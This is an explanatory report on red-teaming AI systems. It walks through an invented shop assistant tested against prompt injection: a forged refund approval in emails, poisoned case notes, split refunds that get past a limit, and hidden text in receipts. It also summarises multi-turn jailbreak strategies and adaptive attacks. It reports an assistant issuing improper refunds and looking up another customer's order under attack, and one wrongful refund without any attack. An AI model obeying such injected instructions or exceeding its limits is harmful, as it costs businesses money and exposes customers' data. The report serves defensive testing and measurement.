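The exploitation phase in the draft covered prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoning of training data and document stores, and attacks hidden in images, audio or generated code. It also covered model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by collecting its answers. NeuralTrust says the Manual groups attacks by the kind of harm they are meant to cause. The shop doesn't train or own its model, so its testers leave out model extraction and training-data poisoning.

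They write an email from an invented customer whose order arrived four months ago. The email contains text that imitates an approval from the shop's returns department. They send it 50 times, each in a new case, and the refund service pays out nine times, a success rate of 18%.

To measure how often the assistant makes this mistake without an attack, they also send 50 copies of the same late request without the false approval. The assistant issues one refund. If the false approval had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time. The single refund in this control group is also a finding, because the assistant should not refund an honest customer's late request either.

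Testers often save the attacks that worked and discard the rest. Without the failed attacks, they can't calculate a success rate, and the developers can't tell later whether a change made the system safer. The shop's testers record every email, reply and refund request, along with the model version and its settings.

In the next phase, testers check whether an attack can outlast the conversation in which it began, and whether it can make the system take actions that its permissions should prevent. The shop's testers find in the case notes that the assistant has sometimes recorded the false approval as a fact. They then send an ordinary email asking about the refund, and the assistant pays it. An email filter would not catch this second message, because the hostile text is already in the notes.

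To test escalation, the testers request two partial refunds of $90 on a $180 order. The assistant issues both, so the $100 limit applies to each payment but not to the whole order. In larger systems, this phase could also test whether an agent with an ordinary user's rights can call a tool meant for administrators, which OWASP calls privilege escalation in its criteria for choosing a testing company (Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026)).

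Testers can easily miss persistence if they clear the system's memory after every attempt. But if they never clear it, one attack can affect the next and distort the success rate. The shop's testers therefore use a fresh case for each of the 50 attempts and test the case notes separately.

In the post-exploitation phase, testers establish what an attacker could gain. According to NeuralTrust, they look at what data an attack exposed and how far the damage could spread, then rate the severity on a consistent scale. The shop's refund service can return no more than the order's price, and only to the card that paid for it. An attacker could therefore get goods for free but couldn't empty the shop's account. The testers also find no other customer's data in the replies.

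Still, an attacker can send more than one email. If each has an independent 18% chance of success, ten emails have an 86% chance of producing at least one refund. The testers rate the finding as high but not critical. If they had rated it by the worst outcome they could imagine, the shop's owner might reasonably have stopped believing the report.

### From the report to a regression test

The reporting phase has to serve different readers. NeuralTrust mentions executives, engineers and compliance staff. The shop's owner needs to know that customers can get refunds they aren't entitled to, and roughly what that could cost. The developer needs the exact emails, settings and logs to reproduce the fault.

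NeuralTrust lists four measures from the draft. Attack success rate is the 18% in this example, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so pass@10 is 86%. The other two help judge a filter. Recall is the share of real attacks it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags. If the shop receives 5,000 harmless emails a day and its filter wrongly flags 2% of them, employees have to check 100 extra emails a day.

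Clients often ask for one overall score, but giving them only that is a mistake because it can hide serious failures. For example, an assistant that resisted 82% of attacks may have paid out money in the other 18%. OWASP's criteria for buyers also favour measures that a client can inspect, such as how often attackers get past a guardrail, over a supplier's own score.

In the last phase, the testers and developers should add a way to detect each confirmed attack and an automated regression test that checks for it in every new version.

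The shop's developer changes the refund service so that the service itself checks the delivery date, the price and any earlier refunds before it pays. The assistant can no longer override these checks, whatever an email contains. The developer also changes the case notes to record an approval as the customer's claim unless it comes from the shop's own records. For detection, the shop sets an alert for any refund request the service rejects, since a working assistant should rarely make one.

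The testers then repeat the attack on the repaired system. They also send 50 valid refund requests to check that the repair didn't stop the attack by blocking every refund.

| Test | Refunds the assistant requested | Refunds the service paid |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair: late request | 1 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Before the repair: late request with a false approval | 9 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| After the repair: late request with a false approval | 8 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
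| After the repair: valid request | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

The assistant is about as vulnerable to prompt injection as before, but the attack no longer produces a refund. The testers can close the finding about the refund service and leave the prompt injection open as a known weakness. If they looked only at the payments, they might conclude that the model now resists the attack, and the shop could then give the assistant a new tool without adding any checks.

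The regression test has three parts. The first sends an invalid request directly to the refund service, which must reject it every time. This part needs few repetitions because the service follows fixed rules. The second sends the hostile email 50 times and records how often the assistant asks for a refund, so that the developer notices if a new model is much easier to deceive. The third sends valid requests. If the developer had only reworded the assistant's instructions, 50 failed attacks would be weaker evidence that the fix worked, because the model's answers vary.

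A common mistake in remediation is to block only the exact phrase the testers used. Teams also forget to clean up, although OWASP lists cleanup among the steps that AI red teaming adopts from conventional red teaming. The shop's testers delete the invented customers and the false approvals in the case notes so that nobody later copies them into the live system.

The provider may change the model on its own schedule, so the shop should run the test at regular intervals as well as after its own changes.

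### OWASP and ATLAS labels for one finding

The refund finding needs OWASP labels for what went wrong and ATLAS labels for how the attacker did it.

| Step | OWASP risk | ATLAS technique (release 2026.05) |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant follows instructions in an email | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection; ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| It saves the false approval in its notes | ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
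| It requests an invalid refund | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency; ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | AI Agent Tool Invocation |

The shop's assistant has tools and memory, so the testers could use ASI02, from OWASP's agentic list, as the main label and keep the LLM labels for readers who use the LLM list. ASI02 also points readers to the refund tool, where the developer made the repair.

The late refund in the control group counts as excessive agency, because the assistant could make a payment without any other check. It gets no ATLAS label, since nobody attacked the system.

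The labels also help a company connect a finding to its other obligations. OWASP's free *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (September 2026) links 51 risks from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act, and standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A compliance officer at the shop could look up excessive agency and find the related controls in whichever framework an auditor or a large customer uses.

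The Crosswalk can show that a control is relevant, but not that the shop has the control or that it works. It will also need a lot of upkeep, because linking 51 risks to 25 frameworks makes 1,275 possible combinations and MITRE updates ATLAS every month. Testers should check an important link against the current version of the framework before they put it in a report.

### Guidance from Japan and Ofcom

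The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* describes the same work in fewer stages, with only three processes. The first covers planning and preparation, and the second covers planning and carrying out the attacks. The work leads to a report on the results and a final report. An annex gives practical detail, and another document contains sample paperwork.

The Japanese guide is mainly for managers and executives at companies that develop or provide AI, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's summary, whereas NeuralTrust describes OWASP's Manual as a hands-on method for practitioners. The Japanese guide accordingly starts with the decision to launch a red teaming exercise. It also gives a role to the manager responsible for the system under test and provides for testing both before and after release (Japan AI Safety Institute). It is sensible to involve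 that manager before the testers find anything, because they will usually have to pay for the repairs.

The first version of the Japan AI Safety Institute guide has a useful sequence for the attacks. Testers try individual prompts, use them to develop attack procedures, and then attack the entire system. The shop's testers could try 30 versions of the false approval on the model alone in an hour or so, then send the most promising ones through the email system. They should also send a few that failed, because a prompt that fails on the model alone may work once the application adds policy documents and case notes.

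Ofcom describes red teaming more narrowly, as attacking a model with a range of prompts to see whether it can generate harmful content. The red team can then address the weaknesses with safeguards such as filters. This definition suits a regulator of online services, whose main concern is what users see. It would suit the shop less well, because the harmful output there is a refund request that no customer sees, and the best fix is in the refund service.

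Ofcom says the people who find the faults may help repair them. A small company may have no choice, and testers understand the attack better than anyone. But if testers design the repair, someone else should run the retest, because testers are likely to try the same attacks they designed the repair to stop.

### What the Manual asks of a small team

Few small companies have a red team, but the shop could cover all eight phases with one security tester, the developer who maintains the assistant, and a few hours from an employee who handles refunds. That employee is easy to leave out but may be the only one who knows which exceptions to the 30-day rule are legitimate.

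A first engagement of this size might take ten working days: two for planning and reconnaissance, one for mapping, four for attacks, one for assessing impact, one for the report and one for the retest. The team could skip model fingerprinting and write one report with a short summary for the owner. It should keep the written scope, the definition of success, the control test, the full record of attempts and the retest, because the results would be hard to trust without them.

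It should also make the obvious repairs first. The developer may need only an afternoon to add a date check to the refund service. If everyone agrees the check is needed, there is little point in spending four days measuring how often an attacker can exploit its absence. The testers can then look for faults that nobody has predicted. This follows the Guide's advice to start small, with critical uses and known areas of high risk.

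The alternative is to buy the testing. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* (2025) estimates that prices range from $25,000 for basic automated tests to $200,000 for a full-system assessment. Forrester warns against economising, but it also sells advice on the subject. If the shop's likely loss is a few hundred dollars a month in wrongful refunds, even the cheapest option would take years to pay for itself, and lowering the assistant's refund limit would be a better use of money. The calculation changes if the assistant can also read customers' private data.

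OWASP's criteria for buyers separate simple systems, such as a chatbot that answers from company documents, from systems that take actions. The shop's assistant is in the second group, so a supplier should test its tool calls and its memory across sessions. According to Help Net Security, signs of a good supplier include attacks designed for the client's system, reproducible results, and a person who checks each serious finding. Warning signs include a stock collection of jailbreaks presented as original work and a promise of complete coverage.

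The shop could test a supplier by asking how it would know that an attack had succeeded. A supplier that would judge by the assistant's reply is probably testing only the model. A better supplier would ask for access to the refund logs.

### Does following the Manual find more faults?

No published study appears to compare teams that use the Manual with teams that don't, which is unsurprising for a document released in October 2026. The case for the Manual therefore rests on reasoning and on the experience of its contributors, many of whom may have learned their methods elsewhere.

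Some of the Manual's advice needs little experimental support. A team can't report a success rate without recording failed attempts, or know whether a repair worked without retesting. The Manual also answers part of Feffer and colleagues' complaint that red teaming had no agreed content, since a client can now ask a supplier what it did in each phase. There is good reason to expect clearer and more repeatable results, but less reason to expect more faults to be found, because maps and reports take time away from attacking. An experienced tester who follows a hunch may find more in a week than a beginner who follows all eight phases.

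Researchers could test this by planting faults in a practice system, assigning teams at random to work with or without the Manual, and giving every team the same number of hours. Faults taken from OWASP's lists would favour the teams with the Manual, which refers to those lists, and the result might not apply to faults that nobody has catalogued.

A company can roughly estimate how many faults its testers are missing by having two teams test the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so if it was equally likely to find any fault, its 10 are about half of the total, which would be about 20. The two teams found 16 between them, which leaves about four undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easier faults.

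## The OWASP AI Testing Guide: from named risks to test cases

Two teams can follow the same engagement procedure and still run very different attacks, because a phase called "exploitation" doesn't specify which tests to run. OWASP's AI Testing Guide provides numbered test cases, each with an objective, a way to test for the problem, signs of failure and a remedy.

OWASP published version 1 of the AI Testing Guide on 26 November 2025 and calls it the first open, community-driven standard for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy (OWASP, 2025). The guide is voluntary, and in September 2026 OWASP still classed the project as an "incubator", its category for projects that are not yet proven.

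### Thirty-two cases in four groups

OWASP's public repository for the guide held 32 numbered case files in December 2025.

| Group | Identifier | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | AITG-APP | 14 | Prompt injection, hallucinations, over-reliance on AI |
| Model | AITG-MOD | 7 | Evasion attacks, membership inference, goal alignment |
| Infrastructure | AITG-INF | 6 | Supply chain tampering, resource exhaustion |
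| Data | AITG-DAT | 5 | Training data exposure, dataset diversity |

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data.

In *owasp-ai-testing*, which summarizes the guide for AI agents, the developer mastepanoski gives a total of 44 test cases, but the identifiers in that summary also add up to 32.

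The test cases split some of the Top 10's risks into narrower ones. Prompt injection has one case for direct attacks and another for indirect ones. Sensitive information disclosure has at least three, because data can leak from the model's answers, from stored user inputs or from the training data. The guide also has cases for bias, toxic output and poor explanations, which have no entries in the Top 10. The guide's leaders, Marco Morana and Matteo Meucci, divide testing into security, privacy and responsible AI in the outline of their November 2026 course (OWASP (2026)). The responsible AI tests could show, for example, that a shop's assistant refuses valid refunds more often when customers write in Spanish, even when nobody is attacking it.

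Version 1 of the guide draws on the 2025 edition of the LLM Top 10, so anyone who links its test cases to the current edition should match the risks by name.

### One case in detail

AITG-APP-02 tests for indirect prompt injection. According to mastepanoski, it checks whether malicious content in outside sources, such as documents and emails, can manipulate the system. The invented online shop could apply it to the PDF receipts that customers attach when they return goods.

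| Part of the case | The shop's version |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find out whether text in a receipt can change what the assistant does |
| Set-up | A copy of the system with two invented customers, and logs of every order the assistant looks up |
| Kind of input | A receipt from the first customer with hidden text that asks for the second customer's order |
| Safe behaviour | The assistant handles the return and looks up only the first customer's order |
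| Evidence of failure | The logs show a request for the second order, or the reply contains details from it |
| Remedy | The order service releases only orders that belong to the customer whose case is open |

The testers should email the receipt to the shop as a customer would, rather than paste its text into a prompt. OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending test inputs through the same route and filters as real untrusted data. For document searches, it also advises checking that the planted text reaches the model before judging how the model responds. The same check is useful here, because the attack will fail without testing the model if the shop's PDF reader drops hidden text.

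Suppose the testers send 50 receipts in different layouts. The hidden text reaches the model in 40 of them, and the assistant looks up the second order in six of those. The overall success rate is 12%, but it is 15% among the receipts whose hidden text reached the model. If the shop later installs a PDF reader that picks up all hidden text, 15% is the better estimate of the risk.

OWASP AI Exchange pairs each attack with a way to detect success. In a simple example, the tester asks for someone's phone number, and the software searches the answer for digits. This would also flag a harmless order number, so a person still has to check the results. For systems that can act, OWASP AI Exchange says that monitoring the actions is usually more effective than scanning the model's text. In its second example, a support ticket contains a hidden request for a password, and the detector looks for a password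 request followed by an action that sends data outside. The shop's testers should record an unauthorised lookup even if no data leaves, because a slightly different attack might succeed in stealing it.

Under the OWASP AI Exchange's rules, a successful attack means a failed test only if the possible harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. A fast response to an alert can make the harm acceptable, but it wouldn't help the shop if the assistant emailed another customer's address within seconds, since nobody could recall the message.

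For this case, mastepanoski lists four remedies: separate outside content from the system's instructions, clean it before the model reads it, check where it came from, and limit what the model can do in response. The shop's remedy is an example of the fourth, which still works after an attack has fooled the model.

### What a company can test on a rented model

The shop reaches its model through an interface, so it can't examine the training data or the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). A rough sort of the 32 cases, based on their titles and mastepanoski's descriptions, suggests that this rules out fewer tests than one might expect.

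| Access needed | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own application and the model's interface | 21 | All 14 application cases, goal alignment, resource exhaustion |
| The same access, but only for part of the test | 6 | Membership inference, supply chain tampering, data minimisation and consent |
| Training data or the systems used for training | 5 | Poisoned training sets, dataset diversity, theft of a model during development |

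Supply chain tampering is in the middle group because the shop can check its own software libraries but not the model files on the provider's servers. For membership inference, mastepanoski suggests comparing the model's confidence on records from its training data with its confidence on other records. The shop probably doesn't know which records the provider trained on, and the interface may not report confidence.

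The shop should get the provider's agreement before it tests for model extraction, because that test involves trying to copy the provider's product.

Testers who can't see a model's weights can sometimes find attacks by using a substitute model. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of an imaginary model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The testers send it pictures and find no harmful evasion attack. They then train a similar model on public horse photographs and use its weights to design altered pictures. Some of these pictures also work on the original model, and one would cause unacceptable harm. The testers' earlier failure to find a harmful attack was therefore weak evidence that the model was safe.

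Training a substitute for a large language model would cost far more than the shop could afford, but the shop could try attacks developed on a freely available model. For the five cases in the last row, it can only ask the provider for evidence and report that it did not run the tests itself.

### Running the cases with garak and Promptfoo

A scanner sends a stored set of attacks to a system, checks each response and records the results. Two common scanners are garak and Promptfoo. OWASP AI Exchange lists NVIDIA as garak's developer and the "Promptfoo community" as Promptfoo's, and describes both as actively maintained. These reviews date from late 2024, so a team should check the current owner, licence and features before building a test programme on either. The owner matters because a company that sells models or security products has an interest in what its scanner finds.

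OWASP AI Exchange includes Promptfoo among its open-source tools, but its review of the tool notes that the red-teaming code was under a proprietary licence.

The reviews don't reliably show which attacks each scanner covers. In their checklist, garak covers direct but not indirect prompt injection, and Promptfoo covers indirect but not direct. But garak can also test instructions placed in documents, and the notes under Promptfoo's checklist describe prompt injection testing in general terms. It would be more reliable to run each scanner on a test system with planted faults and see which ones it finds.

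A scanner's results also depend on which part of the system the tester scans. If the shop scans the rented model directly, it learns nothing about its own email filter or refund service. OWASP AI Exchange advises sending attacks to the application's interface, so that the test includes the production filters. Chhabria, a security engineer, describes a Promptfoo test harness for agents that browse the web. It puts malicious instructions on a web page, for example in invisible text, and the agent fetches the page as it would in normal use.

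Scanners have more trouble with what happens after the model responds, and so does Microsoft's PyRIT. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, worked with OWASP AI Exchange on *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), which found that PyRIT does not itself model an agent's state, its permissions or the tools it runs. When a PyRIT test gives an agent a temporary administrator role, the role exists only in the conversation. The model may claim to have opened a restricted database when there is no database, or when the real one would have refused the request.

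Any scanner that reads only text is likely to have the same problem. The shop can reduce it by connecting the scanner to the refund logs, which takes some programming.

Scanners can also reword or encode an attack to get it past a filter. OWASP AI Exchange gives limited weight to a system's resistance to such variations. This resistance mostly stops casual attackers, because determined ones can use the same tools. A filter that stops 95% of a scanner's variations may deserve little credit if the other 5% can expose customers' data.

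### From a finding to a regression test

A scanner's alert counts as a finding only after someone has reproduced it and confirmed the damage. The tester then saves the input, the system's settings and the detector, and labels them with the test case's identifier and version, such as "AITG-APP-02, version 1". The developers add them to the automatic checks that run before each release. As with the refund fault, the shop would test both the assistant and the service behind it.

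A large set of checks produces false alarms even when nothing has changed. Suppose the shop automates the 21 cases it can run in full, and each raises an alarm when its success rate is unusually high, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per release. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per release is 1 − 0.95^21, or about 66%. Developers who see a false alarm before most releases will soon ignore the checks.

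One solution is to repeat any case that raises an alarm, with fresh attempts, and delay the release only if it raises a second one. The chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.25% for each case, or about 5% for at least one of the 21 cases. But a small, real deterioration will also go undetected more often. A direct request to the order service doesn't need this rule, because a single wrong answer is a fault.

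OWASP AI Exchange recommends rerunning the tests at least before deployment and reviewing the choice of attacks as methods change. It also suggests saving any attacks that the company left out of its tests because it accepted the risk. For example, the shop might leave out attacks that make its assistant reveal other customers' order numbers while those numbers are useless to a thief, but it would need those attacks again if it began accepting order numbers as proof of identity.

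### The agentic guide

Agents need more tests than version 1 provides. Only one of its 32 titles, AITG-APP-06, mentions agent behaviour, although cases such as plugin boundary violations also apply to agents. For agents, OWASP AI Exchange recommends a separate guide that it made with the CSA. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) came out on 28 May 2025, and Huang (2025), its lead author, organises it into 12 categories of threat:

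- authorisation and control hijacking
- failures of the people or systems that should check the agent
- interaction with critical systems
- manipulation of goals and instructions
- exploitation of hallucinations
- chains of effects and how far damage can spread
- poisoning of the knowledge base
- manipulation of memory and context
- attacks on coordination between agents
- exhaustion of resources and services
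- supply chain attacks
- actions that nobody can trace

Testers who look only for damage can easily overlook the last category. At the shop, a tester could issue an improper refund through the assistant and then ask the developer to use the logs to find the email that caused it. If the developer can't, the shop won't know which other refunds to check, even if it recovers the money from this one.

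The agentic guide leaves out risk ratings, conventional application testing and detailed repair plans. Huang wrote it mainly for teams of experienced testers and developers. A shop with one security employee would probably have to limit its testing to a few categories, starting with control hijacking, memory and employee approval of large refunds.

OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking that each control works in normal use before attacking it in any of these tests. Suppose the shop's developer never switched on the approval rule for refunds over $100. A tester who started with an attack might report bypassing human approval, and the developer would spend days hardening the rule when it only needed to be switched on.

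### Untested categories as findings

OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to decide in advance which parts of a system they will cover, how deeply, and with how many inputs. It also tells them to name any threat category they did not test, because "coverage gaps are findings". Otherwise, if a report doesn't mention attachments, for example, a reader may assume they passed when nobody tested them.

The shop's report could include a table like this:

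| Area | Status | What the report records |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in receipts | Tested | Six unauthorised lookups in 50 attempts |
| Older messages quoted in an email | Not tested | The team ran out of time, and the developer will test this before the next release |
| Poisoned training data | Not tested | The provider holds the data, and the shop has asked for evidence |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | The shop has one agent |

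A gap in coverage needs a reason and someone responsible for it, but testers shouldn't give it a severity score because it isn't a vulnerability. The quoted messages matter more than the training data here because any customer can write one and the shop can test them itself.

Suppliers have reason to dislike the rule, since a list of gaps makes their work look incomplete. Clients can help by agreeing on the gaps with the supplier before the test and not treating a long list as a sign of poor work. A supplier with ten days can't test everything, so if the client demands an empty list, the supplier is likely to leave out real gaps.

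### Does a list narrow the testing?

Shared test cases make results easier to compare and pass on. The shop can give AITG-APP-02 to a new employee or a different supplier and expect them to test the same weakness. Shared cases can also discourage the habit Feffer and colleagues observed of returning to easy risks, because a tester who has to account for 32 cases will find it harder to spend the whole week on jailbreaks.

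The identifier alone doesn't make a test repeatable, though. One supplier could test AITG-APP-02 with a crude instruction in a web page, and another with a receipt carefully tailored to the shop. Their attacks might succeed 2% and 30% of the time on the same system. To compare suppliers or releases, the shop needs the same inputs, settings and definition of success each time.

The greater risk is that teams test only what is on the list. As with any fixed set of tests, developers can tune a system to pass the published examples, and the list also has gaps. OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking that a deleted document disappears from the search index and any stored search results, but none of the 32 titles mentions this. If the shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30, the assistant could keep finding the deleted policy and promise refunds that the shop no longer offers. This could happen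 without an attacker, and a team could complete every test on the list without noticing it.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much a list narrows testers' attention, but a company can collect some evidence itself. It could reserve a third of each engagement for attacks the testers invent, and record whether each serious finding came from a listed case or from this free time. If most of the serious findings keep coming from the free time, the company should give it a larger share. The shop can then add a test case for each new finding, starting with a check that the assistant no longer quotes the 60-day policy.

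## Measuring results: Cisco's comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks

Testers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate (ASR), such as the invented shop's 18%, from nine improper refunds in 50 emails. Buyers often compare models by their ASRs, but the rate depends on the test as well as the model. In May 2026, the networking and security company Cisco published a study showing how much a ranking of models can change when the attacker can keep talking after a refusal.

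### Fifteen models and two kinds of attack

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Developers of closed models keep the weights private.

In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 hostile prompts and had one chance to respond to each. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt each message to the model's last reply. Cisco ran 6,986 of these multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model if it spread them evenly. Attackers gave the model a role to play, made the request ambiguous, reworded it after a refusal, split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, or escalated gradually.

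| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Multi-turn place (1 = lowest rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 14 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | 13 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | 15 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | 11 |
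| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 12 |

The other six models, four from Anthropic and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12.2% and 16.2%.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar single-turn attack success rates, so a buyer who compared only those would have missed that more than twice as many multi-turn attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn rate and the lowest multi-turn rate. Gemini 3 Pro did better than all three Nova models against single-turn attacks but far worse than any of them against multi-turn attacks.

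Turning on reasoning, which makes Grok 4.1 Fast work through a problem before it answers, also cut its multi-turn rate by about half. A published rate for the model therefore means little unless the tester says whether reasoning was on.

The choice of strategy mattered less than the choice of model. Across all 15 models, the strategies' success rates ranged only from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play. Within each strategy, success rates against the most and least resistant models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

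### How firm the ranking is

Chance could explain some of the small differences between models. With 466 attacks, a rate near 12% has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points, so the study can't rank the six models with rates between 11.2% and 13.5%. The real margin is wider, because attacks in the same conversation affect one another. Even if each conversation counts as only one observation, chance is unlikely to explain the 13.5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

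It is harder to tell what counted as a success. Conley and Chang used the labels Cisco's testing process had already given each attack and did not judge the answers again. They don't report what share of the labels came from people or how often the labellers agreed. They describe the rates as valid under Cisco's definition of success, which is fair, but an outsider can't check how strict that definition was.

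It is also harder to compare single-turn rates with multi-turn rates than to compare models within one test. An attacker with several turns can always open with a single-turn attack. If both tests had the same goals and attacks, extra turns could not reduce the attacker's chances, yet all three Nova models had much lower rates in the multi-turn test. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different attacks or goals. Cisco sorted the single-turn prompts by content such as hate speech and profanity, and the multi-turn attacks by categories such as murder and prompt extraction.

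*MultiBreak* (2026) provides better evidence that conversations expose more weaknesses, because it used the same harmful goals in single-turn and multi-turn tests and still found higher success rates over several turns. But a multi-turn method can also look better because it had more chances. According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), published attacks often bundle prompt wording, retry rules and the number of attempts, so readers can't tell which of them caused a higher success rate.

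Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. The rule flags eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate. It would not flag a model that failed 60% of the time on both tests, so a buyer would do better to set a limit for each rate.

Cisco has a commercial interest in the results. It concludes that companies need protection outside the model, and it sells such protection in AI Defense, a product it says the findings inform. The conclusion is still reasonable and matches David C's advice. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the five developers did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

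Cisco also found wider gaps between single-turn and multi-turn rates at companies whose public statements emphasise capability, and narrower gaps at those that emphasise safety. This claim is weaker, because five companies are too few to establish a pattern and models from the same company differed widely. GPT-5.4's rate was 22 percentage points higher in multi-turn attacks, while its two smaller versions remained among the more resistant models.

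The study also tested models without a customer's system prompt, filters or tools. Its results could help the shop choose a model, but they don't measure how often the shop's assistant would pay an improper refund.

### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. The paper likens a breach of the first condition to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the old one, a comparison that adding more patients would not make fair.

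Testers' choice of goals can change the success rate even if the models and methods stay the same. In Cisco's multi-turn test, 61.3% of attacks in the murder category succeeded, compared with 3.7% in the bomb-threat category. A test with 80% murder prompts and 20% bomb-threat prompts would have an expected success rate of 0.8 × 61.3 + 0.2 × 3.7, or about 50%. With the proportions reversed, the rate would be about 15%. Cisco deliberately included prompts with high success rates, so its figures don't estimate how often ordinary users would get harmful answers.

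Some goals on researchers' lists aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts from an earlier jailbreak study, which had reported success rates of 31% to 52% without a jailbreak. One prompt asked how to use adult dating apps successfully. Ten others were about political activities, and they judged that an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. A model that answers the other nine may be behaving properly, but the test counts it as unsafe.

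A buyer has the same problem with a supplier's prompts. If the shop's supplier counts every answer about a competitor's products as a failure, the failure rate will be high even if none of those answers could harm a customer.

### The number of attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, as with the shop's ten emails. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a 2% chance per attempt becomes about 64% over 50 attempts. Two suppliers could therefore correctly report 2% and 64% for the same attack on the same system.

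Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some goals are much easier than others. Suppose testers have 100 goals and the average chance of success is 2% per attempt. If every goal has a 2% chance, 50 attempts at each will achieve about 64 of them. If ten goals have a 20% chance and the other 90 have none, the average is still 2%, but 50 attempts at each will achieve only those ten. Applying the formula to an average can therefore greatly overstate the attacker's success.

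Calculating the success rate for repeated attempts from the rate for a single attempt can also give too low a figure. An attacker who reads each refusal and changes the next message may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. The chance can also fall, for example if the shop blocks the sender. Testers should therefore measure success after one, ten and 50 attempts rather than calculate the later figures from the first.

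Chouldechova and colleagues found that published comparisons had mixed these measures. In one, a jailbreak method appeared to succeed 89% of the time and a rival method 31%. The researchers who ran that comparison had generated 392 responses per goal with the first method and judged the most promising one, but had judged only one response per goal with the rival. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses would include at least one success 98% of the time.

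Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, without any jailbreak. They made the model's answers highly random and sent each request 50 times. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, although that study used a different judge. Much of a sophisticated attack's apparent power may therefore come from repetition, so a fair test gives the plain request the same number of attempts.

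Conley and Chang report success per attack, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. If those attacks were independent, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11.2% per attack would mean a success in about 43% of conversations. The true figure is probably lower, because successes tend to occur in the same conversations, but a buyer who reads 11.2% as the risk per conversation would underestimate how often attackers succeed.

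### What no successes can prove

If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 3%. At a 3% success rate, the chance of 100 straight failures is about 5% (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the result rules out only higher rates with 95% confidence. For any large number of attempts that all fail, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% success rate at the same confidence takes 299 attempts with no successes. By the quick rule, ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The attempts must be close to independent, so 300 small rewordings of one email are much weaker evidence than 300 different attacks.

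Kaur also shows that a test with no failures can be strong evidence about common failures but almost worthless for rare ones. Suppose a developer claims to have halved a model's failure rate, and 520 test prompts produce no failures. If the claimed drop is from 1% to 0.5%, that result is about 14 times as probable at the lower rate as at the higher one. If the claimed drop is from 0.1% to 0.05%, the result is only about 1.3 times as probable at the lower rate, so the test barely distinguishes the improved model from the old one.

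A high success rate can be equally uninformative. Kaur points out that if a supplier's method breaks 90% of both well-protected and badly protected systems, the result doesn't help buyers tell which kind they have. The shop could ask for the supplier's typical success rate on similar systems, or have the supplier attack the assistant before and after a repair. Kaur's examples are calculations, not measurements of real suppliers. They are most useful before a test, when the buyer can still change the number of attempts.

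### Attackers who know the defence

Many tests use a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed. A real attacker can study the defence and change the attack to get around it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

Two published defences show how large the difference can be. One marks parts of the prompt so that the model can tell which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that as few as 1% of a fixed set of prompt injections succeeded against them. When researchers adapted the attacks with an automated search, more than 95% succeeded against each defence. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second.

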